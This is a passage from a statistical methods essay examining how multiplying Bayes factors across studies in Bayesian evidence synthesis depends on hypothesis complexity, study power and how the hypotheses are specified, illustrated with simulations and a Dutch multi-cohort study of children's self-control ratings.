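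Older methods for combining p-values show the same contrast. A one-sided p-value is the probability, if there is no effect, of an estimate at least as far in the predicted direction as the observed one. Under the normal approximation it equals 1 − Φ(z), so the log product against the unconstrained hypothesis is a constant plus the sum of log(1 − p), the basis of a method Karl Pearson published in 1933. The log product against the complement is the sum of log((1 − p)/p), which is George's method with the sign reversed. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, observe that Pearson's method is most sensitive to the largest p-value, which here belongs to the study that most contradicts the theory. They also find George's method very similar to Stouffer's, which adds up the z-values. For studies of equal precision, adding z-values is equivalent to averaging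 the estimates, so the product against the complement ranks sets of results much as a pooled analysis would. This is why it recovers the right direction from weak studies, although its size means something quite different from a pooled result.

Recovery is also slow. With a noncentrality of 0.2, the log product after 25 studies has a mean and standard deviation of about 9. In roughly one synthesis in ten, the product still favours the wrong direction by more than 10 to 1.

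### Three predictions at once

Simulation 11 tests the true hypothesis that all three small coefficients are positive. Each coefficient is the same size as the one in simulation 9, so the two simulations differ only in the number of constraints. With 25 participants per study, support for the hypothesis fell as studies accumulated, even when it was compared with its complement.

The complement no longer mirrors the hypothesis, because the hypothesis covers one of the eight combinations of signs and the complement covers the other seven. When the noncentrality is 0.2, each estimate has the right sign 58% of the time, so all three have the right signs in only about 19% of studies. In the rest, at least one estimate has the wrong sign, so some part of the complement fits the data better than the truth does.

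A rough calculation can treat the three estimates as uncorrelated. At a noncentrality of 0.2, the expected log Bayes factor per study is then −0.41 when the true hypothesis is tested against the unconstrained hypothesis, three times the value for one coefficient, and −0.33 when it is tested against the complement. Using the complement lowers the noncentrality at which the true hypothesis starts to gain support only from 0.39 to about 0.32, whereas for a single direction it lowers that threshold to zero.

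With 200 participants per study, the hypothesis gained support quickly against both alternatives. Under the approximation, the expected log Bayes factor per study is 0.57 against the unconstrained hypothesis, also three times the figure for one coefficient, and above 0.8 against the complement. More constraints therefore multiply both the gains from informative studies and the losses from uninformative ones. Volker and Klugkist find that testing each of the three directions separately against its own complement restores support at both sample sizes.

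### When the effect is exactly zero

Simulation 10 tests whether the predictor with no effect has a positive coefficient. Neither this hypothesis nor its complement is a good description, because the true value lies on the boundary between them. Against the unconstrained hypothesis, the product's support for a positive effect fell as studies accumulated, as an analyst would want. It fell at about the same rate whether studies had 25 or 200 participants, because z has the same distribution at any sample size when the effect is zero.

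When Φ(z) is uniform, the log Bayes factor for a hypothesis against its complement, log[Φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))], has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81. The log product is therefore a random walk whose typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of studies.

| Studies | Standard deviation of the log product | Chance of more than 10 to 1 either way | Chance of more than 1,000 to 1 either way |
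|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 4.1 | 56% | 9% |
| 25 | 9.1 | 80% | 45% |
| 150 | 22 | 92% | 76% |

If the true effect is zero, the product of the Bayes factors from 25 studies has a 40% chance of favoring a positive effect in every study by more than 10 to 1, and a 40% chance of favoring a negative effect in every study by more than 10 to 1. Volker and Klugkist found that support was even on average, but individual runs often gave considerable support to one side or the other.

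Larger studies do not make misleading Bayes factors rarer when both hypotheses are equally wrong. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, consider a perfectly fair balance and two hypotheses, that it reads too low and that it reads too high. In large samples, the posterior probability of "too low" is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, rather than settling at one half. One study therefore has an 18% chance of favoring one hypothesis or the other by more than 10 to 1, whether it has a hundred measurements or a million. If all the studies measured one common effect and the analyst pooled their data, the chance would stay at 18%. If the analyst instead multiplies the studies' separate Bayes factors, the chance that the product passes 10 to 1 in either direction rises with every study.

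Yang and Zhu also describe a case that polarises as the product does. An analyst tosses a fair coin many times and compares a probability of heads of 0.4 with one of 0.6, which are equally wrong. After 1,000 tosses, the posterior probability lies between 0.01 and 0.99 in only 27% of data sets, and after a million tosses in under 1%. As tosses accumulate, the posterior strongly favours one hypothesis or the other at random. Each toss moves the log Bayes factor by 0.41 in one direction or the other, so one study of a null effect, tested against the complement, adds as much variance to the log Bayes factor as about 20 tosses.

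Yang and Zhu tried to explain why Bayesian analyses of evolutionary trees often give probabilities near 100%, even for trees that contradict each other. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar overconfidence in economics and neuroscience. It also cites theoretical work in which the log Bayes factor of two equally misspecified models behaves like a random walk in large samples.

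Comparing a synthesis's results against both the unconstrained hypothesis and the complement exposes much of the problem. For 25 studies of a null effect, the product of the Bayes factors favours a positive effect over the unconstrained hypothesis only about 5% of the time, but over the complement 50% of the time. Volker and Klugkist advise treating a contradiction between the two comparisons as a sign that considerable uncertainty remains.

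### A hypothesis that is partly false

Testing against the unconstrained hypothesis gives no such protection when a false prediction is combined with true ones. Simulation 8 combines three studies of the hypothesis that three coefficients are all positive, when two are positive and one is exactly zero. In small samples, the unconstrained hypothesis had more support. As sample and effect sizes grew, the false hypothesis became better supported, and its support kept increasing relative to both the unconstrained hypothesis and the complement.

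In a large study, the posteriors of the two positive coefficients lie almost entirely above zero, so the fit depends only on the share of the third coefficient's posterior that lies above zero. Because that coefficient is truly zero, the share is again uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the estimates are uncorrelated, the complexity is 1/8, and the expected log Bayes factor against the unconstrained hypothesis is log 8 − 1, or 1.08 per study. The estimates in the simulation were negatively correlated, which lowered the complexity to about 0.09 and raised the expected value to about 1.4. Three large studies like these would then give about 60 to 1 in favor of a false hypothesis, and 25 with uncorrelated estimates would give more than 100 billion to 1.

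With uncorrelated estimates, each constraint that the data clearly satisfy adds 0.69 to the expected log Bayes factor, and each constraint on an effect that is zero subtracts 0.31. One clearly true prediction therefore more than offsets two predictions about effects that do not exist, and the theory gains an expected 0.08 per large study. If all three predictions are about effects that do not exist, it loses an expected 0.92.

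Volker and Klugkist call the behaviour in simulation 8 undesirable but not surprising. The hypothesis is very close to the truth, and Bayes factors favour whichever hypothesis is closest to the process that generated the data. They add that support can keep growing only if no parameter's true value violates the hypothesis. If the third coefficient were negative, its posterior would eventually lie almost entirely below zero, and the fit would fall to nearly zero.

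The product can keep favoring a false hypothesis for a long time, however. Suppose the hypothesis predicts three positive coefficients and two are clearly positive. It still gains support on average as long as the third effect is less than about 0.9 standard errors below zero. Two correct predictions can therefore mask a real effect in the wrong direction in every study of a synthesis. How serious this mistake is depends on the theory. If the theory says that an overall construct raises the outcome, one null indicator out of three is a minor error. If the null coefficient is the one that distinguishes the theory from its rivals, the product supports the theory because of predictions that the rivals share.

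Simulation 7, by contrast, tests a plainly false hypothesis, that the three coefficients are all negative when all three are positive. Support for it was lower than for the unconstrained hypothesis at every sample size, and fell as sample and effect sizes grew. With uncorrelated estimates and a noncentrality of 0.7, the expected log Bayes factor is −3.3 per study. Testing against the complement instead of the unconstrained hypothesis gave almost identical results, because the complement contains about nine-tenths of the unconstrained prior.

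### Comparison with random-effects meta-analysis

Van Wonderen and colleagues ran the two methods on the same simulated studies, each comparing an experimental group with a control group. The average true effect was 0, 0.2 or 0.5 standard deviations. The true effects varied between studies with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.3, the first and third quartiles in 189 published meta-analyses in psychology. Each study had between 20 and 200 participants in total, in steps of 20. For each of the 60 combinations of these settings, they generated 1,000 sets of 30 studies and combined the first two studies of a set, then the first three, and so on up to 30.

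Van Wonderen and colleagues counted the meta-analysis as supporting a positive effect if the whole confidence interval for the average effect lay above zero, and the synthesis as supporting one if the product of Bayes factors was at least 2. That threshold is lenient, and they also report results for a posterior model probability of 0.91, which corresponds to a product of about 10. The stricter threshold matters most when the comparison is with the unconstrained hypothesis, because the product for three studies then cannot exceed 8, even if all three fit perfectly.

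When the average effect was zero, the meta-analysis, using a 95% interval, wrongly supported a positive effect less than 5% of the time. The synthesis did so about half the time when it tested a positive effect against its complement, because of the random walk described above. When it tested a positive effect against the unconstrained hypothesis, it rejected the positive effect at least 80% of the time with five studies and almost always with 30. The formula above predicts 85% and 98% when every effect is exactly zero.

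An average effect of 0.2 separated the alternatives most clearly. No study had anything like the 788 participants needed for 80% power. The meta-analysis often missed the effect with fewer than 30 studies but improved steadily as studies accumulated. The results of the synthesis depended on the alternative:

- Against the complement, the synthesis consistently supported a positive effect, almost regardless of sample size or the number of studies.
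- Against the unconstrained hypothesis, it behaved much like the meta-analysis when the true effects varied little. When they varied a lot, support was low and fell further as studies accumulated.
- Against the null hypothesis, it rarely supported a positive effect when the true effects varied little, and adding studies strengthened the null.

For the product to favour a positive effect, the effect must be much larger relative to its standard error when the alternative is the null than when it is the unconstrained hypothesis. Suppose each study's prior carries as much information as one participant, and the true effect is exactly 0.2 in every study. With 200 participants per study, the expected log Bayes factor for a positive effect over the null is −0.68 per study, so 30 studies give odds of several hundred million to one for the null, which is false. The expected value turns positive at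 about 375 participants, where the true effect is nearly two standard errors from zero, compared with 0.39 standard errors against the unconstrained hypothesis. A reviewer of typical psychology experiments who tests a small effect against the null should therefore expect the product to favour the null more strongly as studies accumulate.

The result against the unconstrained hypothesis has a different explanation, and here the synthesis is arguably right. If the true effects average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, about a quarter of them are negative. "Positive in every study" is then false, and has only a 23% chance of holding even for five studies. Negative effects are clearer in larger studies, so the expected log Bayes factor falls from −0.07 with 20 participants per study to −0.25 with 200. The meta-analysis is also correct in supporting a positive average.

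Under the same conditions, the synthesis against the null hypothesis favoured a positive effect more strongly as the studies got larger, because large negative estimates count only weakly for the null. With more than 120 participants per study, adding studies increased the support further, so the product increasingly favoured "positive in every study" even though a quarter of the true effects were negative.

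With an average effect of 0.5, all the methods supported a positive effect more than 80% of the time once studies had more than 60 participants. But the joint hypothesis that the effect is positive in every study was often false. When the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.3, about 5% of them are negative, and the chance that 30 studies contain no negative effects is only 23%. Most syntheses of 30 studies that supported the joint hypothesis were therefore wrong about at least one study, usually one whose true effect was only slightly negative. As in simulation 8, a violation that is small relative to the standard error does little to reduce support for the hypothesis.

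### One small study or one contrary study

Van Wonderen and colleagues also examined how much a single unusual study can change the combined result. They took the condition with an average effect of 0.5 and 140 participants per study, and replaced the first study with one that had an average effect of −0.5. This made little difference when the hypothesis of a positive effect was tested against the null hypothesis or the complement. Against the unconstrained hypothesis, support for a positive effect dropped drastically. Restoring it in 80% of the syntheses took at least 15 supporting studies when the true effects varied little and at least 30 when they varied a lot. The meta-analysis was also affected, but about ten supporting studies were enough.

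These numbers follow from the ceiling of 2 on each supporting study's Bayes factor. The contrary study's estimate is on average about three standard errors below zero, which gives a Bayes factor of about 1/370, so it takes at least nine supporting studies to bring the product back above 1. One time in five, the contrary estimate falls 3.9 or more standard errors below zero by chance, and recovery then takes about 15 or more supporting studies.

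Replacing the first study with one that had only 30 participants, by contrast, made hardly any difference, and none once the synthesis contained at least five studies. Volker and Klugkist appear to have found the opposite. In their simulations 1 and 2, three studies test the true hypothesis that three coefficients rise in order. The studies have equal sample sizes in simulation 1, while in simulation 2 one of them, chosen at random, has only 25 participants. The small study substantially reduced the average support. When the predictors explained 9% of the variance, three studies of 400 participants each gave more support than two of 800 each and one of 25, despite having 425 fewer participants in total.

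The small studies in the two papers differ in how much they can detect. A study with 30 participants and a true effect of 0.5 has a noncentrality of about 1.35, far above the threshold of 0.39. Its expected log Bayes factor against the unconstrained hypothesis is about 0.46, so it supports the true hypothesis only slightly less than a study of 140 participants, for which the value is 0.67. In Volker and Klugkist's linear-regression study with 25 participants, each predicted step between coefficients is only about 0.14 standard errors, so the study contains almost no information about their order.

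A study without information lowers the log of the product on average. When the true coefficients are equal, the fit of an ordering averages 1/6, the same as its complexity, so the Bayes factor averages 1 and, as with a single direction, its log averages less than 0. In simulation 1, the true ordering overtook the unconstrained hypothesis in most runs at about 400 participants for small effects, 100 for medium ones and 50 for large ones. In the linear-regression study, each step in the ordering was 0.3 to 0.4 standard errors at those sample sizes, close to the threshold for a single direction.

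Volker and Klugkist report the size of the combined support, whereas van Wonderen and colleagues report how often it exceeds a Bayes factor of 2. Five large studies in van Wonderen and colleagues' design give a product of about 28 against the unconstrained hypothesis, and replacing one of them with the study of 30 participants lowers it to about 23. Both are well above 2, so the drop does not show up in the acceptance rate. The number of participants alone does not determine whether a small study will raise or lower the product, so a reviewer deciding whether to include one needs to know its noncentrality under a plausible effect size.

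## When the specification of the hypotheses decides the verdict

The noncentrality of a study depends partly on how the analyst sets up the hypothesis, and so does its complexity. Two analysts can therefore agree about a theory, receive the same data and reach different products. The argument has four steps:

1. The way a study measures and analyses its variables determines the complexity of its hypothesis.
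2. The complexity determines how much the study can add to the product and how easily it subtracts.
3. Researchers can reasonably measure and analyse the same variables in more than one way.
4. Two reasonable analyses of the same studies can therefore give different pooled verdicts, although neither the theory nor the data have changed.

### How data handling changes complexity and power

Only some choices in a study's design and analysis change the complexity of a hypothesis. The hypothesis that an effect is positive has a complexity of 1/2 whether a study uses a questionnaire or a gambling task, and whether it fits a linear or a logistic regression. Complexity changes when the analyst changes the number of constraints or the correlations between the estimates. Cutting a continuous predictor into three groups turns one slope into an ordering of three means, which lowers the complexity to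 1/6. Replacing a scale score with its three items turns one direction into three, which lowers it to 1/8 if the estimates are uncorrelated. Studies often differ in this way unintentionally. *Robust longitudinal multi-cohort results* describes how hard it is to combine cohorts that assess one concept with different questions or subsets of items.

The second step is right about gains but incomplete about losses. The complexity, c, sets the ceiling of 1/c against the unconstrained hypothesis, but a poor fit can lower the product without limit at any complexity. Complexity also matters against the complement, where there is no ceiling, as rearranging the earlier formula shows:

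BF against the complement = f / (1 − f) × (1 − c) / c

The last factor is 1 for a direction, 5 for an ordering of three means and 7 for three positive, uncorrelated coefficients. If a direction and an ordering had the same fit, the ordering's Bayes factor would be five times as large in every study. They rarely have the same fit, however, because data that establish a trend often leave the exact order in doubt.

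Data handling also changes power, which the four steps leave out. Suppose a study finds that risk-taking declines with age, as the theory predicts, with a slope two standard errors below zero. Suppose also that ages are normally distributed and that any groups the analyst forms are equally large, with means on the fitted line. If the analyst splits the sample at the median age, the two halves differ by 1.6 standard errors. With three groups, neighbouring groups differ by only 0.9 standard errors, because each comparison uses two-thirds of the participants and a narrower spread of ages.

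| Treatment of age | Hypothesis | Fit | Bayes factor against the unconstrained hypothesis | Bayes factor against the complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In years | The slope is negative | 0.977 | 1.95 | 43 |
| Two groups | Young above old | 0.945 | 1.89 | 17 |
| Three groups | Young above middle above old | 0.634 | 3.8 | 8.6 |

Which specification receives more support depends on the alternative. The ordering has the largest Bayes factor against the unconstrained hypothesis and the smallest against its complement. Five such studies would favour the ordering over the unconstrained hypothesis by about 790 to 1, and the slope by about 28 to 1. Against their complements, the same studies would favour the ordering by about 48,000 to 1 and the slope by about 150 million to 1.

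A loss of power can reverse a verdict even if the complexity stays the same. If the true slope has a noncentrality of 0.45, above the threshold of 0.39, the product of Bayes factors against the unconstrained hypothesis tends to grow. A median split lowers the noncentrality to 0.36, so the product tends to shrink, although both hypotheses have a complexity of 1/2.

### A predictor left whole or cut into three groups

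Volker and Klugkist examined such choices in simulations 3 to 6, in which every hypothesis is true. Each run generated three studies with the six correlated predictors described earlier. One study had a continuous outcome and used linear regression, while the other two had yes-or-no outcomes and used logistic and probit regression. All three had the same number of participants, which ranged from 25 to 800 across settings. The predictors together explained 2%, 9% or 25% of the variance (small, medium and large effects). Volker and Klugkist multiplied the three Bayes factors and repeated each combination of settings 1,000 times.

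Simulations 3 and 4 concern the predictor with the largest effect. Simulation 3 keeps it continuous and tests whether its coefficient is positive. Simulation 4 splits it into equal thirds and tests whether the means rise from the low to the medium to the high group, after adjusting for the other five predictors.

In simulation 3, the true hypothesis had more support than the unconstrained one in most runs at every sample size when effects were medium or large. When effects were small, this took at least 50 participants per study. That pattern agrees with the threshold of 0.39, because the noncentrality in the linear-regression study with a small effect is about 0.3 with 25 participants and 0.45 with 50. With enough data, the product of the Bayes factors stopped at its ceiling of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which gives a posterior model probability of 8/9 from even prior odds.

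In simulation 4 the ceiling for the product was 216 (6 × 6 × 6). The product reached it with 800 participants per study when effects were medium and with 400 when they were large. The ordering had less support than the plain direction at up to 100 participants when effects were small, at up to 50 when they were medium, and at 25 when they were large. With small effects and the smallest samples, the unconstrained hypothesis had more support than the true ordering.

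Three large studies can therefore support the theory by 8 to 1 or by 216 to 1, and the second figure comes from an analysis that discards information. Dividing the predictor into four groups would raise the maximum to 24 × 24 × 24, or 13,824 to 1. Volker and Klugkist acknowledge that their results might seem to encourage this, but they advise caution because the advantage exists only against the unconstrained hypothesis. When tested against its complement, the hypothesis that stated only the direction of the effect quickly reached a posterior model probability close to 1 at every effect size.

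A critic could reply that the two analyses compared here are not both sound. Volker and Klugkist themselves say that researchers commonly categorise continuous predictors despite advice against it.

### One scale score or three separate items

Simulations 5 and 6 address that criticism because both analyses are defensible. Three of the predictors have equal, small effects and represent indicators of one construct, such as questions about the same attitude. Simulation 5 averages them into a scale score, as researchers commonly do, and tests whether its coefficient is positive. Simulation 6 enters the three items separately and tests whether all three coefficients are positive. Both analyses include the other three predictors as controls.

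The scale score beat the unconstrained hypothesis in most runs in every condition except the smallest studies with the smallest effects. It reached its ceiling of 8 with 400 participants when effects were medium and with 100 when they were large. Averaging the three items makes the combined effect easier to detect because their errors partly cancel.

The separate items needed much larger studies to beat the unconstrained hypothesis in most runs, with 400 participants when effects were small, 100 when medium and 50 when large. In the linear-regression study, the noncentrality of each item is between about 0.45 and 0.6 at those sizes. At half those sizes it is between 0.33 and 0.40, which is below the threshold or barely at it. In studies larger than these, the items did far better than the scale. Their complexity is about 0.09, so their cumulative Bayes factor over three studies can reach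 at most about 1,300.

Testing the hypothesis about the items against its complement instead of the unconstrained hypothesis made little difference, as in simulation 7. Small studies still counted against the true hypothesis about the items but supported the true hypothesis about the scale.

### Two true hypotheses with opposite verdicts

With only three studies, the specifications differ only in the strength of the evidence they give, but in a longer synthesis they can lead to contradictory verdicts. Suppose every study measures three items with uncorrelated estimates, and each item has a noncentrality of 0.3. The average of the three estimates has a standard error 1/√3 times as large, so its noncentrality is 0.3 × √3, or 0.52. Each item's noncentrality is below the threshold of 0.39, and the average's is above it.

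The hypotheses "the average is positive" and "all three are positive" are both true in every study, and both analysts used the same responses. Against the unconstrained hypothesis, the expected log Bayes factor per study is 0.087 for the average and −0.062 for each item, which adds up to −0.185 for "all three are positive". Over 20 studies, the cumulative log Bayes factor averages +1.7 for the first hypothesis and −3.7 for the second, or about 5.7 to 1 for the first and 40 to 1 against the second.

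The contradiction occurs only in a limited range of noncentralities, as the same calculation for 20 studies shows:

| Noncentrality of each item | Noncentrality of the average | Expected log product, all three positive | Expected log product, average positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.35 | −8.3 | −0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | −3.7 | +1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | +4.5 | +5.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.73 | +20.0 | +11.0 |

When each item has a noncentrality below about 0.23, both products tend to count against the theory. Between 0.23 and 0.39 they tend to disagree. Above 0.39 both favour the theory, and from about 0.55 upwards the product from the separate items is larger. An analyst would therefore gain by separating the items if they expect large studies and by averaging them if they expect small ones.

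These figures are averages over many syntheses, and a single synthesis can differ widely from them. With a noncentrality of 0.3 per item, the log product over 20 studies has a standard deviation of about 6.4 for the separate items and 3.2 for the item average. The hypothesis on the item average is favored over the unconstrained hypothesis in roughly seven out of ten syntheses, and the hypothesis on the separate items in roughly three out of ten.

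The two analyses still disagree when each hypothesis is tested against its complement. The expected log product for the average rises to about +19, because its hypothesis and complement are mirror images. For the three items it stays slightly below zero, because 0.3 is just under the value at which three constraints start to gain support over their complement.

Pooling the data would reconcile the two verdicts, if the studies used the same items on the same scale. The combined estimate would then typically be about 1.3 standard errors above zero for each item and about 2.3 for the average. The Bayes factors against the unconstrained hypothesis would both favour the theory, at 6.0 for "all three are positive" and 1.98 for "the average is positive". The reversal comes from dividing by complexity again in every weak study, when the fit that would justify it cannot be reached in any single study.

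The two analysts are answering different questions, since "all three are positive" is a stronger claim than "the average is positive". Each Bayes factor is correct for its own question. The difficulty arises when a reviewer reports either product as the support for one theory about the construct.

### Different specifications within one synthesis

In all these simulations, the three studies in a set tested the same hypothesis. Volker and Klugkist varied the specification only between sets to make the comparison easy, but they acknowledge that reviewers are more likely to want the method when specifications differ within a set. Van Wonderen and colleagues tested the same direction in every simulated study, so their simulations do not cover mixed specifications either.

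A mixed synthesis gives studies unequal influence for reasons that have little to do with their quality. Suppose one study tests a direction, another an ordering of three means, and a third the three correlated items of simulation 6. If the data fit all three hypotheses perfectly, the Bayes factors are 2, 6 and about 11. On the log scale, the study with three items then supplies about half of the total evidence, and the study with one direction about a seventh.

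The imbalance does more harm when the studies disagree. Three direction studies with perfect fit give a product of 8. One ordering study with a fit of 0.02 contributes 0.02 / (1/6) = 0.12, which lowers the product to 0.96 and cancels the evidence from the other three.

A study that tests an ordering can have such a low fit even when its data support the theory in a looser form. In the example from the start, the young, middle-aged and old have mean risk-taking scores of 5, 6 and 3. If the one-point difference between the young and the middle-aged is 2.05 standard errors, the probability that the young truly score higher than the middle-aged is 0.02, and so is the fit of the full ordering. But the old score 4.1 standard errors below the young, so the hypothesis of a downward slope has a fit of almost 1 and a Bayes factor of 2. The same study therefore multiplies the product by 0.12 if the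 analyst specifies the full ordering and by 2 if the analyst specifies a downward slope, a seventeenfold difference.

Specific hypotheses can also hide contrary results. A study that perfectly fits an ordering hypothesis contributes a Bayes factor of 6, which cancels a Bayes factor of 1/6 from a direction study. That direction study has a fit of 0.083, and its estimate lies 1.4 standard errors on the wrong side of zero. Volker and Klugkist expect that one or two studies may largely determine the total in a mixed synthesis, but leave open how serious the problem is.

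### Four cohorts and one ordering

The project on children's self-control problems mentioned in the first section is a real example of a mixed synthesis. Kevenaar, Zondervan-Zwijnenburg and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian evidence synthesis in case of multi-cohort datasets*, analysed ratings of Dutch children by the children themselves, their mothers, fathers and teachers. Each informant answered eight questions, such as whether the child acts without thinking, on a scale from 0 to 2, so totals run from 0 to 16. Higher totals mean more problems.

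They compared three hypotheses: that all four informants give the same mean score, that children report most, followed by mothers, fathers and teachers, and that the order is exactly the reverse. The data came from four cohorts: the Netherlands Twin Register, Generation R in Rotterdam, TRAILS in the north of the Netherlands, and YOUth. In each cohort, they tested only the part of each hypothesis that involved the informants available there. The table gives the posterior model probabilities for children aged 8.5 to 10.5 with complete data.

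| Cohort | Children | Mean scores | All equal | Children report most | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin Register | 3,229 | Mother 3.21, father 2.85, teacher 2.09 | < 0.001 | 1.000 | < 0.001 |
| Generation R | 230 | Mother 2.77, father 2.96, teacher 1.89 | < 0.001 | 1.000 | < 0.001 |
| TRAILS | 225 | Child 3.90, mother 4.63 | 0.089 | < 0.001 | 0.910 |
| YOUth | 192 | Mother 3.86, teacher 2.16 | < 0.001 | 1.000 | < 0.001 |
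| All four | | | < 0.001 | 1.000 | < 0.001 |

The combined result gives a probability of 1.000 to the second hypothesis, under which children report the most problems. But TRAILS was the only cohort that asked children of this age to rate themselves, and there the mothers reported more problems than the children.

The Twin Register explains this. Mothers there gave scores 1.1 points higher than teachers did, a difference of about 15 standard errors. The reverse order requires teachers to give higher scores than mothers, and the odds against that have roughly fifty digits. TRAILS favored the reverse order over the second hypothesis by more than 900 to 1, which is far too little to offset the Twin Register. The product therefore selected the least poorly supported of the three hypotheses.

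The set lacked a better hypothesis, in which mothers report the most problems, followed by children, fathers and teachers. For the younger group, this ordering makes the same predictions as the second hypothesis in the Twin Register, Generation R and YOUth, and the same prediction as the reverse order in TRAILS. The combined evidence would therefore favor it over the second hypothesis by more than 900 to 1. Moving children to third or last place would give the same result, because no cohort compared young children's own ratings with those of fathers or teachers.

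Kevenaar and colleagues added a complement to cover orderings outside their three hypotheses, but only in cohorts with at least three informants. In Generation R, the complement had a probability of 0.738 and the second hypothesis only 0.262, because fathers reported slightly more problems than mothers. The combined result still favoured the second hypothesis, again because of the Twin Register. The comparison excluded TRAILS, the cohort that contradicted the second hypothesis, because it had only two informants.

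The results for children aged 10.5 to 12.5 show how much the choice of fragment matters. Generation R had no teacher ratings for this group, so it compared only mothers and fathers. It now favoured equal means, with a probability of 0.736. The Twin Register had all four informants for 186 children, who rated themselves highest, with a mean of 3.96 against 3.27 from their mothers. TRAILS, with 1,695 children, again found the opposite, as the children's mean was 3.96 and their mothers' was 4.64. The second hypothesis again reached a combined probability of 1.000.

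Kevenaar and colleagues also repeated the analysis after filling in missing ratings statistically, which left three cohorts. Generation R and TRAILS both favoured the reverse order, with probabilities of 0.967 and 0.922, and the combined probability of the second hypothesis was still 1.000.

They argue that the cohorts' fragments can be combined because every informant appears at least once and the fragments overlap enough. That condition is too weak, because a chain of comparisons supports an ordering only if every link holds, and in the younger group the link between children and mothers rested on one cohort, TRAILS. Even perfect support for that link would have given a Bayes factor of at most 2 against the unconstrained hypothesis, while the Twin Register and Generation R could each contribute up to 6.

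Kevenaar and colleagues report the inconsistency. They call the evidence consistent only for parents reporting more problems than teachers, and warn that the combined result can differ from the hypothesis supported in most cohorts. The probability of 1.000 alone does not show that the data mostly concern parents and teachers.

### The defence from risky predictions

A defender of the method can accept all these figures and still deny that they reveal a fault. On this view, a specific hypothesis that survives a test deserves more credit than a vague one, so the Bayes factor should depend on how the hypotheses are specified.

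The idea goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who valued theories that rule out most of what could happen. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, illustrate it with an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. One theory predicts rain in Turin on exactly three days next month, and another predicts rain on only the third, fourth and seventh. A 30-day month has more than a billion possible patterns of wet and dry days. The first prediction allows 4,060 of them and the second allows one, so a success for the second theory is far more impressive.

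Their own example applies this to Bayes factors. Veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder receive one of two treatments, A or B. The vague hypothesis is that A succeeds in less than half of cases and B in more than half, which covers 25% of a uniform prior. The specific hypothesis is that A succeeds in 20% to 30% of cases and B in 70% to 80%, which covers 1%. In the imagined data, A succeeds in exactly a quarter of cases and B in three-quarters. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* gives these Bayes factors against the unconstrained hypothesis:

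| Hypothesis | 4 patients per treatment | 20 patients per treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.64 | 3.89 |
| Specific | 4.37 | 16.53 |

Data from 8 patients support the specific hypothesis more strongly than data from 40 support the vague one. The specific hypothesis is also riskier, because its Bayes factor falls quickly towards zero once the results leave the predicted range. Van Dongen and colleagues add that testing a specific hypothesis is more informative on average, whether the evidence is for or against it. With 20 patients per treatment, the expected absolute log Bayes factor is 6.32 for the specific hypothesis and 3.14 for the vague one.

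This defence succeeds when the theory itself makes the sharper prediction. If a theory holds that risk-taking declines steadily through adulthood, a peak in middle age would refute it. The ordering of three age groups is then what the theory predicts, and a study that confirms it should count more in the theory's favour than one that finds only a downward slope. The study with means of 5, 6 and 3 should also count heavily against the theory.

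The defence fails when the sharper prediction comes from how the analyst handled the data. Suppose a theory predicts that a construct raises an outcome, and three questionnaire items are imperfect measures of the construct. When a regression includes all three, each coefficient measures what that item adds beyond the other two. The theory makes no prediction about that, so the analyst has added the requirement that all three coefficients be positive. Counting the result for or against the theory would credit or blame it for that added requirement. A useful check is whether the theory's supporters would count it as a failure of the theory if the vaguer prediction held and the sharper one did not.

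A Bayes factor depends only on the probability of the data under each hypothesis, so it cannot distinguish a hypothesis chosen in advance from one found by searching the data. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher who judges evidence by how severely a test probed a claim, makes this argument in the Error Statistics post *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022). Van Dongen and colleagues accept that Bayes factors ignore how researchers planned to collect the data, but reply that severity belongs in the choice of hypotheses and the design of the experiment. Mayo (2025) responds that being insensitive to error rates does not by itself protect a method from the errors caused by biased selection.

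In their reply, van Dongen and colleagues make the credit for a risky prediction depend on how it was chosen, which a table of published Bayes factors does not record.

Choosing which measure to report after seeing the data can reverse the cumulative verdict. Suppose an effect does not exist, and every study records two unrelated measures of it. An analyst who fixes one measure in advance and tests for a positive effect against the unconstrained hypothesis has an expected log Bayes factor of −0.31 per study. If the analyst instead reports whichever measure gives the larger Bayes factor, the expected log Bayes factor is log 2 − 1/2, or +0.19. After 20 studies, the log product averages −6.1 for the first analyst, which is about 460 to 1 against the false hypothesis of a positive effect. For the second, it averages 3.9, which is about 48 to 1 in favor of that hypothesis.

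Selection can also happen without any intent to mislead. Kevenaar and colleagues took their second hypothesis from an earlier study that had found the same order of informants in Twin Register data, and that data partly overlaps with the Twin Register sample they analysed. They based the reverse order on a study that had found the opposite pattern for children and mothers in a sample that overlaps with TRAILS. The two hypotheses did best in the cohorts that had suggested them. Kevenaar and colleagues disclose both overlaps, but a prediction is not risky when it is tested on the data it came from.

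### Conditions under which specification decides the result

The specification of the hypotheses is likely to decide the size or the direction of the product under any of these conditions:

- The studies are large, the alternative is the unconstrained hypothesis, and reasonable specifications differ in complexity. The product then approaches a ceiling that depends only on the complexities.
- The studies are small, so that separate constraints have noncentralities below about 0.39 while a combined measure has one above it.
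- One synthesis mixes hypotheses of different complexity, and the most specific one fits either very well or very badly.
- Studies test different fragments of a theory, and only one or two of them test the fragment in dispute.
- The set of hypotheses omits the pattern that the data follow, so the product rewards the hypothesis that fails least badly in the largest study.
- Analysts choose cut-points, items or measures after seeing results, or take a prediction from data that they then use to test it.

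## From support for study hypotheses to support for the theory

Even if none of these conditions applies, the product supports the studies' own hypotheses, which are distinct from the theory. For example, the theory might be that willingness to take risks falls with age, while a study's hypothesis is that the slope of its questionnaire score on age is negative. The hypothesis follows from the theory only under the auxiliary assumptions that the questionnaire measures willingness to take risks, that older respondents answer as candidly as younger ones, and that the sample resembles the population. If one of these assumptions fails, the theory can be true and the study's hypothesis false, or the reverse.

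### The Bayes factor for the theory

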